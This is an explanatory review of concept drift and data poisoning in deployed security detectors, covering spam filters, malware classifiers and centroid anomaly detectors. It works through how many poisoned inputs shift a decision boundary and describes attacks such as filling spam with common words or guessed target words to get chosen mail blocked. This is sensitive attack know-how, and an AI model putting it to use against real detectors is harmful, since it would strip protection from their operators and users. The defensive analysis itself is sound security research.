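# Concept drift and data poisoning in deployed detection models: the effect of rare and repeated inputs

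## How deployed detectors learn, drift and are poisoned

In computer security, a detector is a trained model that scores an input as harmful or harmless. The input may be a file, an email, a network connection or a prompt to a language model, and the score determines whether it is allowed through. Attackers change their methods, and ordinary software changes too, so a detector trained on last year's data tends to get worse. Security researchers call this *concept drift*, although strictly the term means only a change over time in which label is correct for a given input. Operators respond by retraining, and much of the new training data comes from the traffic that the detector screens. This creates an opportunity for *data poisoning*, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants.

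Some inputs to a detector resemble almost nothing in its training data, and others arrive thousands of times. Either kind can shift the boundary between "allow" and "block" at the next update, whether or not an attacker sent them.

### From input to training set

Suppose a developer uploads an Android app to an app store. Software first turns the app into features, which are measurable properties such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The model maps those features to a score, and the store blocks the app if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. The inputs at which the verdict changes form the decision boundary. This boundary depends on both the model and the threshold, so the operator can move it by changing the threshold alone.

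Spam filters go through the same steps in a simpler form. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes SpamBayes, a statistical filter that scores each word or other token by how often it occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter then compares a score for the whole message with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

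After the detector's verdict, an input may leave no trace, or it may be given a label. The label can come from an analyst, from a sandbox (an isolated machine that runs the file and records what it does), or from commercial virus scanners through a service such as VirusTotal. Some systems use the model's own verdict as the label, called a pseudo-label. Reliable labels take time. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes long sandbox queues and an even greater shortage of human analysts, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) says the same delay limits the usefulness of monitoring a malware detector's error rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) notes that VirusTotal's labels, which arrive faster, are not always consistent. It suggests waiting until they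 settle, but the detector stays out of date during the wait.

Humans are more likely to label unusual inputs than ordinary ones. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that rejects doubtful predictions, so that the operator can quarantine the inputs until an expert reviews them. In active learning, the operator picks a few new inputs for human labelling, often ones the model is uncertain about.

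Labelled inputs can then enter the next training set. Alam and colleagues update their experimental detectors once a month. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a basic version of retraining for spam, in which the learner adds a new batch of mail labelled as spam to the old spam and refits the spam model to all of it. The new batch may contain real spam, attack messages or both, and this method treats them alike.

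An experiment by Arp and colleagues gives some idea of how much the make-up of the training set matters. They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones, taking the malicious apps from Chinese app stores in one run and from Google Play in the other. With the features of Drebin, an Android malware detector, the classifier found 96.4% of the malware in the first run and 84.6% in the second. It had learned, in part, to recognise where apps came from, as the address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless.

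### What can move the boundary

A frozen model is one whose parameters, threshold and stored reference data all stay fixed, so no input can move its decision boundary. It gives the millionth copy of a message the same score as the first, and misclassifying an unusual file does not change it. Inputs affect later decisions only if a person or an automatic process retrains the model, recalculates the threshold or updates a baseline of normal behaviour.

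Retraining is the obvious way to poison a detector, but attackers can also manipulate its alarm threshold, which is easier to overlook. In an invented example, a team can handle 1,000 alarms a day, and each morning a script sets the threshold at the score of the previous day's 1,000th-highest input. An attacker sends 1,000 junk messages with very high scores, which raises the next morning's threshold above the scores of all other inputs. A real attack with a middling score then passes, although nobody has changed the model. The trick is crude, and the analysts would probably notice the junk. Operators still have a reason to recalibrate, because, as Arp and colleagues point out, a threshold that looks right on test data can behave quite differently on the more varied traffic of a real network.

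Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, so it needs a baseline, which is a record of what is usual. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists among its drawbacks that an attacker might teach the system to accept his activity as ordinary. In industrial plants, sensor readings drift as equipment ages, and operators often retrain attack detectors on readings from normal operation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

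The same taxonomy reports few poisoning cases outside the laboratory, which it attributes to the attacker's need for control over training. In the cases it reports, including attacks on Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, the attackers relied on the systems being continuously updated.

### Three kinds of change

Let *x* be the features of an input and *y* its true label. Statisticians distinguish three ways the data can change after training.

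*Covariate shift* is a change in p(x), how often different inputs occur. An update to Android's programming interface causes it when both harmless and harmful apps begin to call new functions. *Label shift* is a change in p(y), the share of harmful inputs, as when malware becomes more common. *Concept drift* in the strict sense is a change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks just like harmless apps in the features the detector uses, so that feature values that used to indicate a harmless app now sometimes indicate malware.

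After a covariate shift, a frozen detector's rule may still be correct, but more of the traffic falls where it had few training examples. If only the share of harmful inputs changes and the inputs within each class look the same as before, the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) and the false negative rate (the share of harmful inputs missed) do not change, but the proportion of alarms that are real rises or falls. Under strict concept drift, the rule itself is out of date. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with attacks in network traffic, adds that this can happen while the observed distribution of the data stays the same. A drift monitor that tests only whether incoming data still resemble the training data would then miss the drift.

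In practice, the three kinds of shift are hard to separate. By Bayes' theorem, p(y|x) depends on p(y), so a rise in the share of malware usually also changes the probability of a label given the features. Barbero and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to say how much error each kind of shift causes, and they follow the custom in security research of calling all of them concept drift. Alam and colleagues do the same. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses a definition that covers any change in the statistical properties of the data that can affect a model's performance. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses the narrower definition of Gama and colleagues, a change over time in the relation between the input data and the target variable.

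The loose usage hides a disagreement about malware. According to *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023), the sources of drift in this field affect only the distribution of inputs, p(x). Alam and colleagues hold that evolving malware mainly changes the relation between features and labels, p(y|x). Either description can fit the same event, depending on the features used. If a new ransomware family occupies a previously empty region of feature space, only p(x) has changed. If the features are too coarse to separate it from backup software, which also rewrites many files in a short time, p(y|x) has changed too.

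Alam and colleagues tried to measure both shifts on two collections of Android apps and found that both grew over the first year of testing. Their measure of concept shift compares a trained network's internal activations on old and new apps. Concept shift is defined in terms of labels, but this comparison uses none, so it is an indirect measure at best.

### Evasion and poisoning

NIST's taxonomy divides attacks on detectors first by when they happen. *Evasion* happens at deployment, when the attacker alters an input until the finished model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 such inputs among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using elaborate mathematics.

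*Poisoning* happens during training, and its effects appear later. The boundary between training and use is less clear for a detector that learns from its own traffic. If a file evades detection and enters the training set labelled "harmless", it poisons later training, whether or not the file's author intended that.

The taxonomy sorts poisoning by what the attacker wants. *Availability poisoning* raises the overall error rate until the detector is useless. In an early attack on spam filters in 2008, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treated the words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. *Targeted poisoning* changes the verdict on a few chosen inputs, such as one particular file, and leaves the rest largely unchanged. A *backdoor* is a learned error that appears only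 when an input contains a trigger, which is a feature chosen by the attacker. It requires more of the attacker, who has to place the trigger in both the training data and the later input.

*Clean-label poisoning* is defined by a limit on the attacker rather than by one of these goals. Every inserted example must carry its correct label. This limit fits malware detection fairly well, because anyone can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, while virus scanners or other outside methods supply the labels. Severi and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy cites, built clean-label backdoors against classifiers of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The spam attack of 2008 comes close to this, since it did its damage through training on messages that were correctly labelled as spam.

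Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. Targeted poisoning can be missed, because errors on three inputs barely change an average over all inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) observes that spammers know the filter's owner will treat their mail as ground truth and train on it. Many other attackers lack this advantage. An attacker can also disguise poisoning as drift. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) warns that poisoned data may lead a drift detector to adapt to unnatural changes. This is a problem for the operator because a system that adapts quickly to real change will be just as quick to adapt to changes staged by an attacker.

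### What "rare" and "repeated" mean

Writers on detection use "rare" in at least three senses. Attacks as a whole may be a *rare class*, a tiny part of all traffic. One *rare family* may have only four examples in a large collection of malware. A single *outlier* may resemble nothing in the training data, but that is little evidence of whether it is harmful. For example, the first program from a new, legitimate compiler can also be an outlier.

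When a class is rare, most alarms are false, because even a small error rate on the much larger common class produces more false alarms than true ones. An average can hide failure on a rare family. A detector that misses every member of a family making up 0.5% of malware loses only half a percentage point of its detection rate. To classify an outlier, the model has to extrapolate. The rejection method of Barbero and colleagues measures how unusual an input is by the share of earlier examples of the predicted class that fit that class at least as badly. A value near zero is a reason to quarantine the input.

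"Repeated" is also imprecise, since it can describe four kinds of input. *Exact copies* are identical to the last byte, so an operator can remove them by comparing checksums. *Near-copies* have different checksums but almost the same features. In the VirusTotal incident, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused the family to be misclassified. A *campaign* is a large number of inputs with a common purpose, which may or may not look alike. The attackers who targeted Gmail's filter, for example, sent millions of emails. Campaigns also come and go without any intent to poison a detector, because malware authors take up whatever techniques are working at the time. In a *slow series*, each input differs slightly from the last, but the first and last inputs are far apart. Baselines of normal behaviour are especially vulnerable to this kind of gradual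 change.

How much a repeated input counts in training depends on whether the operator removes duplicates. If one poisoned message appears 1,000 times in a training set of 100,000 emails, the poisoning rate (the poisoned share of all training examples) is 1%. If the operator keeps one copy of each email and the other 99,000 are all different, the rate falls to about 0.001%. If the 1,000 messages are near-copies instead, the rate stays at 1% unless the operator can recognise them. An input can also be both rare and repeated, because a file with unusual content is still unusual after its author has submitted 500 variants of it.

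### Why a small shift matters: the base rate

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. If it catches 99% of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs). About 9% of its alarms are therefore real (99 / (99 + 1,000)).

Small changes to the same example show where the sensitivity lies.

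| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Attacks double to 200 | 198 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Detection falls from 99% to 50% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| False positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 99 | 2,000 | 5% |

If the boundary shifts so that the detector flags one more harmless input in every thousand, the probability that an alarm is real falls about as much as it would if the detector lost half of all its detections. The shift also doubles the number of false alarms analysts have to review.

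Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, with less favorable numbers. He assumed a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only two-thirds of alarms are real, and at 1 in 1,000 only about 2% are. He feared that staff would learn to ignore the alarms, but his evidence on human tolerance came from power stations and factories because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Twenty years later, Arp and colleagues found the same fallacy in some of the 30 security papers they reviewed. They recommend reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, alongside the share of attacks found.

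If the operator of the detector in the first example retrained it on its own verdicts without checking them, about 91% of the new examples labeled "harmful" would be harmless. Of the nearly one million new examples labeled "harmless", only one would be wrong, and it would be the attack that the detector had missed.

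## Theory: how far rare or repeated examples can move a boundary

One wrong label among nearly a million is usually harmless when the input is of a common kind, because thousands of correctly labelled examples outweigh it. But if nothing else in the training set resembles the mislabelled example, the model has no other evidence about that kind of input, and the example's influence depends largely on a setting in the training procedure.

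### The weight of a few examples

*Ridge regression* is about the simplest trained classifier in which one can calculate how far rare or repeated examples move the boundary. It gives each feature a weight and scores an input by adding up the weights of the features present. Training finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors on the training examples plus a penalty of L times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is a form of *regularisation*, meaning any rule that stops a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could.

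Suppose that one feature, say a web address, occurs in only k training examples, and that these examples are identical and have no other features. Their label Y is 1 if they are harmful and −1 if they are harmless. The weight w of the address affects the error on those k examples and no others, so training minimises

k(Y − w)² + Lw²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means that k(Y − w) = Lw. Solving for w gives

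w = kY / (k + L)

With L = 10 and Y = 1, the weight is 0.09 for one example, 0.5 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. The penalty has the same effect as adding L imaginary examples that contain the address and have a label of zero, so one real example has little effect when L is 10. If L is 0.1, a single example gives a weight of 0.91.

An attacker can also increase the combined weight by putting more unique features in each example, which removing duplicates does not prevent. If the examples contain m features that occur nowhere else, the same calculation gives those features a combined weight of kmY / (km + L). One file with ten unique strings therefore affects later files that contain all ten as much as ten copies of a file with one unique string affect later files that contain that string.

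Poisoned examples move the weight much less when harmless examples also contain the address. If j harmless examples contain it, the weight becomes (k − j) / (k + j + L). With a hundred harmless examples and no poisoned ones, the weight is −0.91. Ten poisoned examples raise it only to −0.75, and the attacker needs a hundred to bring it to zero. Without the harmless examples, the same ten would have given the address a weight of 0.5.

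When a program sums the squared errors and L is fixed, the absolute number of poisoned examples is a better guide to their effect than their share of the training set. Some programs instead average the squared errors over all N training examples, which makes the effective L grow with N. A setting equivalent to L = 10 for 100,000 examples is equivalent to L = 100 for a million, so the weight of ten copies falls from 0.5 to 0.09. In such programs, the poisoned share is the better guide.

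### Word scores in a spam filter

The word scores in SpamBayes follow similar arithmetic, which Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, sets out. For each word w, the filter computes the share of spam messages that contain it, b(w), and the share of legitimate messages that contain it, g(w). The raw score is p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w)). A word that has occurred in one spam message and in no legitimate mail gets a raw score of 1, as if it were certain proof of spam. Robinson corrects this with a weighted average:

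f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word never seen before, and s is the strength of that assumption. Robinson derives the formula by treating each message containing the word as a toss of a possibly biased coin, with a beta distribution for the prior belief about the bias. He suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5, which gives a word seen only once, in a spam message, a score of 0.75.

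SpamBayes uses a weaker assumption. Its settings file, *spambayes Options.py* (Peters, 2002), has x = 0.5 and s = 0.45. A word seen in a single spam message then scores (0.225 + 1) / 1.45, or about 0.845, and after ten spam messages it scores 0.98, so most of the rise from 0.5 comes from the first message. By default the filter also ignores every word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 (Peters, 2003, *Back to language issue (long)*). A word it has never seen therefore has no influence, but one spam message in training is enough to make that word a strong sign of spam.

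The developers had evidence for choosing 0.45. According to the comments in the file, setting s to zero is "a disaster", and all testers reported that a value near 0.4 worked best. But those tests measured error rates on collected mail, and a value that minimises errors on ordinary mail may not be the best one when a sender is trying to mistrain the filter.

If the two classes differ greatly in size, one spam message can turn a word that has often appeared in legitimate mail into an indicator of spam. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, imagines a filter trained on 30,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages. The word "fudge" occurs in 100 of the legitimate messages and in no spam, and it scores 0.002. If one of the spam messages had contained it, the score would be 0.749. The score rises this much because p(w) compares the share of each class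 that contains the word. One spam message in 100 is 1%, while 100 legitimate messages in 30,000 are only 0.33%.

SpamBayes had an experimental option to soften such jumps by giving less weight to the counts when the classes were very unequal. With the option on, the two scores for "fudge" were 0.287 and 0.687. Peters proposed turning it off because users with lopsided training data kept adding examples of the larger class and got frustrated when the scores hardly moved. He also thought the jump was useful, because training the filter on the first spam containing "fudge" solves the problem at once.

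To get legitimate mail blocked, an attacker has to raise the spam scores of many words, and a single long message can contain many words. Raising the score of one word is not enough, because strong evidence both for and against spam leaves a message's overall score in the "unsure" range.

### What regularisation decides

The constants L and s both set how much weight the training procedure gives its default, measured in number of examples. With L = 10, the first example moves the ridge weight 9% of the way from zero to the label. With s = 0.45, the first message moves the word score 69% of the way from 0.5 to the raw score.

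Setting s to 10 would make SpamBayes learn new words much more slowly. A word seen in one spam message would score 0.545 and a word seen in two would score 0.583, both inside the band that the filter ignores. A word seen in three would score 0.615, high enough for the filter to count it. An attacker would have to send three messages instead of one, but the filter would also be slower to learn the vocabulary of a real new spam campaign, since the formula treats the attacker's messages and real spam alike.

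### Why a model has to fit rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that even a cleverer training method could, from the data alone, learn from rare genuine examples and ignore rare false ones.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and lighting. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which is what "long-tailed" means. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about one in n of all inputs, more examples of it are likely to appear later, and a model that has learned the label of the single example will probably classify them correctly. If the subpopulation is much rarer, learning the label has practically no benefit. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so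 an algorithm has to learn the useless labels in order to learn the useful ones.

He calls this *memorising* a label and defines it by comparing the probability that the model predicts an example's label when trained with that example and when trained without it. If the difference is large, say above 0.5, the model has memorised the label, because it could not have worked the label out from the other data.

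His main theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

The factor τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman calculates it for n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations with a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these left unfitted adds at least about 0.47/n to the error. In a problem with ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

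The theorem also covers wrong labels. If the observed label is more likely to be right than any other by a margin κ, the penalty for not fitting it is multiplied by κ. For example, if 5% of the labels on single examples are false in a two-class problem, the margin is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and fitting the single examples keeps nine-tenths of its benefit. In a well-populated region, however, the surrounding examples show the right label, so memorising a false one can only do harm.

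Feldman wrote about accidental errors and outliers, but an attacker's false example can look just like them. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the same point about mislabelled data in general, which it describes as statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. In the Zipf example there are about 8,500 single examples, and an attacker would have to add about as many false ones before fitting single examples stopped being worthwhile on average. But he may need only one to make the detector miss a particular kind of file. A model that fits one example also tends to treat other members of the same subpopulation in the same way, which makes memorising useful but also spreads the attacker's error.

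An operator can get around this result, but with trade-offs. The theorem counts every error equally, whereas a security team may accept lower average accuracy to avoid one damaging miss. The argument also assumes that the algorithm sees only features and labels. An analyst who disassembles the file or checks who submitted it has information that can distinguish a rare genuine example from a planted one. For rare inputs, a second, independent source of labels is therefore more useful than a better method of fitting the model.

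Limiting memorisation by a general rule can greatly reduce accuracy. Feldman points to *differentially private* training, which strictly limits how much any one example can change the model. In results he cites from Papernot and colleagues, such training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against 99.2% without the limit. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7% against 92.8%. Such losses can fall disproportionately on rarer subgroups, which in malware detection would be the small families.

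It is less certain how far the argument extends beyond the theoretical model. Feldman and Zhang found support for it in image classification, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports what it calls the first empirical check on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how well the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets, and warns that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong. Malware collections have small families and security labels are noisy, so both the argument and the warning apply.

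### A baseline that updates itself

Anomaly detectors often learn without labels. For a simple method called *centroid anomaly detection*, theory gives exact numbers for how far inputs can move the boundary. The detector uses the mean of n past inputs as a centre and flags every new input more than a radius r away. It includes inputs within that radius in the mean and discards the rest. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) lists several intrusion detection systems built on this method.

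Suppose an attacker has an exploit that lies a distance D outside the sphere. He cannot alter the stored data, but he can send new inputs. His best move is to send a point just inside the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre to the exploit, because that is the farthest point on that line that the detector still accepts. This moves the centre, and the sphere with it, slightly toward the exploit, and he places the next point just inside the new edge. Once the centre has shifted by D, the detector accepts the exploit.

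If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. The steps get smaller as the pile of old data grows. After a attack points they add up to about r·ln(1 + a/n), so a shift of D takes about

a = n(exp(D/r) − 1)

If the detector instead forgets old data at a fixed rate, so that n stays the same, every attack point moves the centre by r/n. The attacker then needs

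a = nD/r

The table gives both numbers for n = 1,000.

| Shift needed | Detector keeps all data | Detector forgets old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 r | 197 | 180 |
| 1 r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 r | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 r | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph proved the exponential bound in 2006 for a detector that never discards old inputs. Kloft and Laskov prove it in a different way and add the linear result. That result is exact if each new input replaces the current mean, and it holds on average if each one replaces a randomly chosen old input. Discarding the oldest input is no safer, because the attacker knows in advance which input will be discarded.

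Another rule replaces the stored input most similar to each new one, which keeps the stored data varied and stops near-copies from piling up. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced linearly under this rule. It also sped up as the number of features grew, and with many features the rule did worse than replacing the mean.

The table assumes that the detector updates after every input. Many operators retrain in batches instead, which makes the attack harder if they keep all their data. Every point in a batch has to fit inside the sphere set by the previous retraining, so a single retraining always moves the centre by less than r. A shift of 3r therefore takes at least four retrainings, and with exactly four the attacker needs 255,000 points. With 30 daily retrainings, about 22,600 are enough. Batches give much less protection to a detector that keeps only its latest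 1,000 inputs. An attacker who can fill that whole window each day shifts the centre by 3r in three days, with the same 3,000 points.

In the same calculation, an attacker who repeatedly sends the same edge point can shift the centre by at most r, because the centre moves towards that point but never past it. To shift it farther, the attacker has to keep moving the point outwards as the sphere moves. Removing exact copies does not stop this series of changing points.

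### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every new input. In practice, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new inputs, and suppose the honest ones stay centred on the original position. When the centre has shifted by D, an average new input pushes it outwards by νr/n through the attacker's share and back by (1 − ν)D/n through the honest share. The two balance at

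D = r · ν / (1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05r. The limit rises to 0.11r with 10% of the traffic and to r with half of it. A shift of 3r requires 75%. They consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because an attack below the critical share fails even with unlimited time.

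A longer memory does not lower this ceiling. The pushes balance at the same point even when the detector keeps all its data, but the boundary moves there more slowly. With n = 1,000 and a 5% share, a detector that discards old data covers 90% of the distance to the ceiling after about 2,400 inputs, counting both honest and malicious ones. A detector that keeps everything takes about 10,300. Sending exact copies lowers the ceiling to νr. This makes little difference at a 10% share, but at 75% it lowers the ceiling from 3r to 0.75r.

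The ceiling assumes that the detector accepts all honest inputs, which may not hold during an attack. As the sphere moves, some honest inputs fall outside it, the detector rejects them, and they stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safety rule. If the false positive rate rises above a limit α, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe state. The ceiling then becomes r(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, it rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r. The rule requires a trustworthy estimate of the false positive rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to make one.

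In a preprint, Kloft and Laskov (2010) compared the theory with web requests recorded at a German research institute and with 20 real exploits. The exploits lay close to the sphere, outside it by 0.06 to 0.18 times its radius. According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply from 5.5% to about 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. They simulated the attack for one exploit, for which the formula put the share needed at 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

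The close agreement supports the formula, but the distances are so short that a long memory gives little protection. At 0.18r, the top row of the table applies, and keeping all the data raises the number of points the attacker needs only from 180 to 197. A long memory has a large advantage only when the target is several radii away, and none of these exploits was nearly that far. The attacker's obstacle here is the volume of honest traffic. On a busy site, 5% of all requests is a lot, but on a small site, or for a baseline that covers a single user, it may be a few dozen requests a day.

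### Following drift and resisting attack

Kloft and Laskov call the result for unlimited memory not very useful in practice, because a detector that never forgets cannot adapt. Suppose a software update suddenly shifts all normal traffic, but not so far that the detector rejects it. In the same model with n = 1,000, a detector that forgets at a fixed rate closes 90% of the gap to the new traffic after about 2,300 inputs, while one that keeps everything needs 9,000. If it has already collected a million inputs, it needs nine million more.

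The number of points the attacker needs scales in the same way. Against the detector with a million stored inputs, a shift of 0.18r takes about 197,000 points if he supplies all the new data. Against the forgetful detector, it still takes 180. Doubling the window doubles the number of points he needs but also doubles the time the detector takes to follow a real change, so the choice of n cannot favour the operator over the attacker. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, which is reasonable where normal traffic changes slowly.

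Limiting the attacker's share of the training data is a better defense, because real change eventually moves most of the traffic together, whereas an attack moves only the attacker's part. Since the ceiling rν/(1 − ν) does not depend on n, an operator who can keep every sender's share small can let the model forget fairly quickly. This works only if the operator can tell senders apart, and an attacker with thousands of hijacked machines will look like thousands of senders. Limiting shares can also slow adaptation to real drift, which often starts small. A rule based on shares would treat a new version of a program that 3% of users have installed much like an attacker with 3% of the traffic.

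### Medians and other robust estimates

A standard statistical method for handling contaminated data is to replace the mean with an estimate that extreme values affect less. The best known is the *median*, the middle of the sorted values. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 values to a single feature with 1,000 honest, normally distributed values, placing them all at the edge of what the detector accepts. If that edge is ten standard deviations from the centre, the mean moves by 0.91 standard deviations. The median moves by only 0.13, to the honest data's 55th percentile, and would move no farther if the attacker's values were a thousand times larger. The median gives less protection as the attacker's share grows. When the attacker supplies 40% of all values, the median shifts by almost one standard deviation,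 and above half, the attacker can choose where it lies.

With many features, the median can lose its advantage over the mean. The sphere already rejects distant points, which are the ones that medians guard against best. Suppose the data have 256 independent features of equal spread. Honest inputs then typically lie about 16 standard deviations from the centre, so the radius r has to be about that large. The attacker can spread his deviation evenly, so that each feature is off by only one standard deviation, which is ordinary for a single feature. If he again adds 100 points to 1,000, the mean shifts by 0.09r, while the median of each feature taken separately gives a larger shift of 0.13r. Estimates that consider all features together can do better against some attacks, but they take more computation.

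Robust methods also need most of the examples that bear on a decision to be correctly labelled, and in a sparse region they may not be. If a training set contains three files of some unusual type and two have false labels, the majority label is false. In the ridge example, replacing squared errors with absolute errors limits each example's influence. For k identical examples with Y = 1, the weight becomes k/(2L), up to a maximum of 1. With L = 10, one example produces a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.09, but ten still produce 0.5 and twenty produce the full weight of 1. Trimming, by contrast, discards the examples that lie farthest out, including the rare genuine cases that a model needs to learn according to Feldman's argument.

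### Where real systems depart from the model

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the stored data and the position of the centre throughout the attack. They defend this by the common principle that computer security should not depend on secrecy, and add that someone who can listen in on the same traffic can estimate the centre fairly well. An attacker who knows less will waste some points. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava tries to estimate the expected minimum number of poisoned inputs when the operator does not know in advance which attack is coming.

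The model also assumes the attack moves in a straight line towards one target, but in real traffic the ideal point on that line may not correspond to a valid input. For the web requests, the features were counts of three-byte sequences, and not every combination of counts corresponds to a string of bytes. The preprint handles this by joining pieces of genuine requests, which makes the resulting requests long and conspicuous. The theory ignores this difficulty and so overestimates the attacker. Kloft and Laskov consider that acceptable in a security analysis, where underestimating the attacker would be worse.

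Other assumptions favour the defender. The detector starts from clean data, and normal traffic stays centred on the same point. If normal traffic drifts towards the exploit, the drift helps the attacker, and the ceiling no longer holds. The model also keeps the radius fixed unless operators adjust it by hand after looking at false alarms. Kloft and Laskov warn that attackers could also poison a radius that updates itself.

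This theory fits large neural networks less well than it fits any spherical detector. These networks have no single centre, and one added example can change many weights at once, so neither the ridge formula nor the moving mean predicts how many poisoned examples it takes to change a verdict. Experiments can measure that number for a given network and attack, but, as Kloft and Laskov point out, they cannot guarantee security, because a guarantee must also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

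## Laboratory attacks: how many poisoned examples change a detector

In the experiments below, researchers trained a detector on clean data, trained it again with poisoned examples added, and counted the new errors. The amount of poisoned data ranges from five files to a tenth of the traffic on a set of network links. It varies this much because the attackers wanted different kinds of error, and because the amount of clean data the poisoned examples had to outweigh ranged from almost none to a lot.

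### Two attacks on a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested two attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, such as every week, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers. The filter always learned the attacker's messages with the correct label, spam.

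Their general attack filled spam with ordinary words so the filter would learn to block legitimate mail. The original training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. After the group added 101 messages containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Using words from an English dictionary did less damage, because a dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings people use in emails.

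The 101 messages were about 1% of the training set by number, but a much larger share by word count. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original messages. A rule that kept extremely long messages out of training would probably have stopped this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that such checks exist and expect attackers to adapt to them, but did not test this.

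The targeted attack was meant to block one particular message that the victim had not yet received, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in it and sends spam containing them. Here the original training set had 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the 20 target messages. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

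One hundred messages aimed at a single email had less effect on it than 101 messages aimed at all email had on the filter as a whole, because the attacker failed to guess some of the target's words. A message containing 90,000 words covers most of what anyone writes, whereas the targeted messages left out half of the words in the target email. The scores of those missing words even fell slightly, because the filter now had more spam messages that did not contain them. SpamBayes classifies an email using at most 150 of its words, choosing those with the most extreme scores, so the words the attacker missed could still keep the email from being marked as spam.

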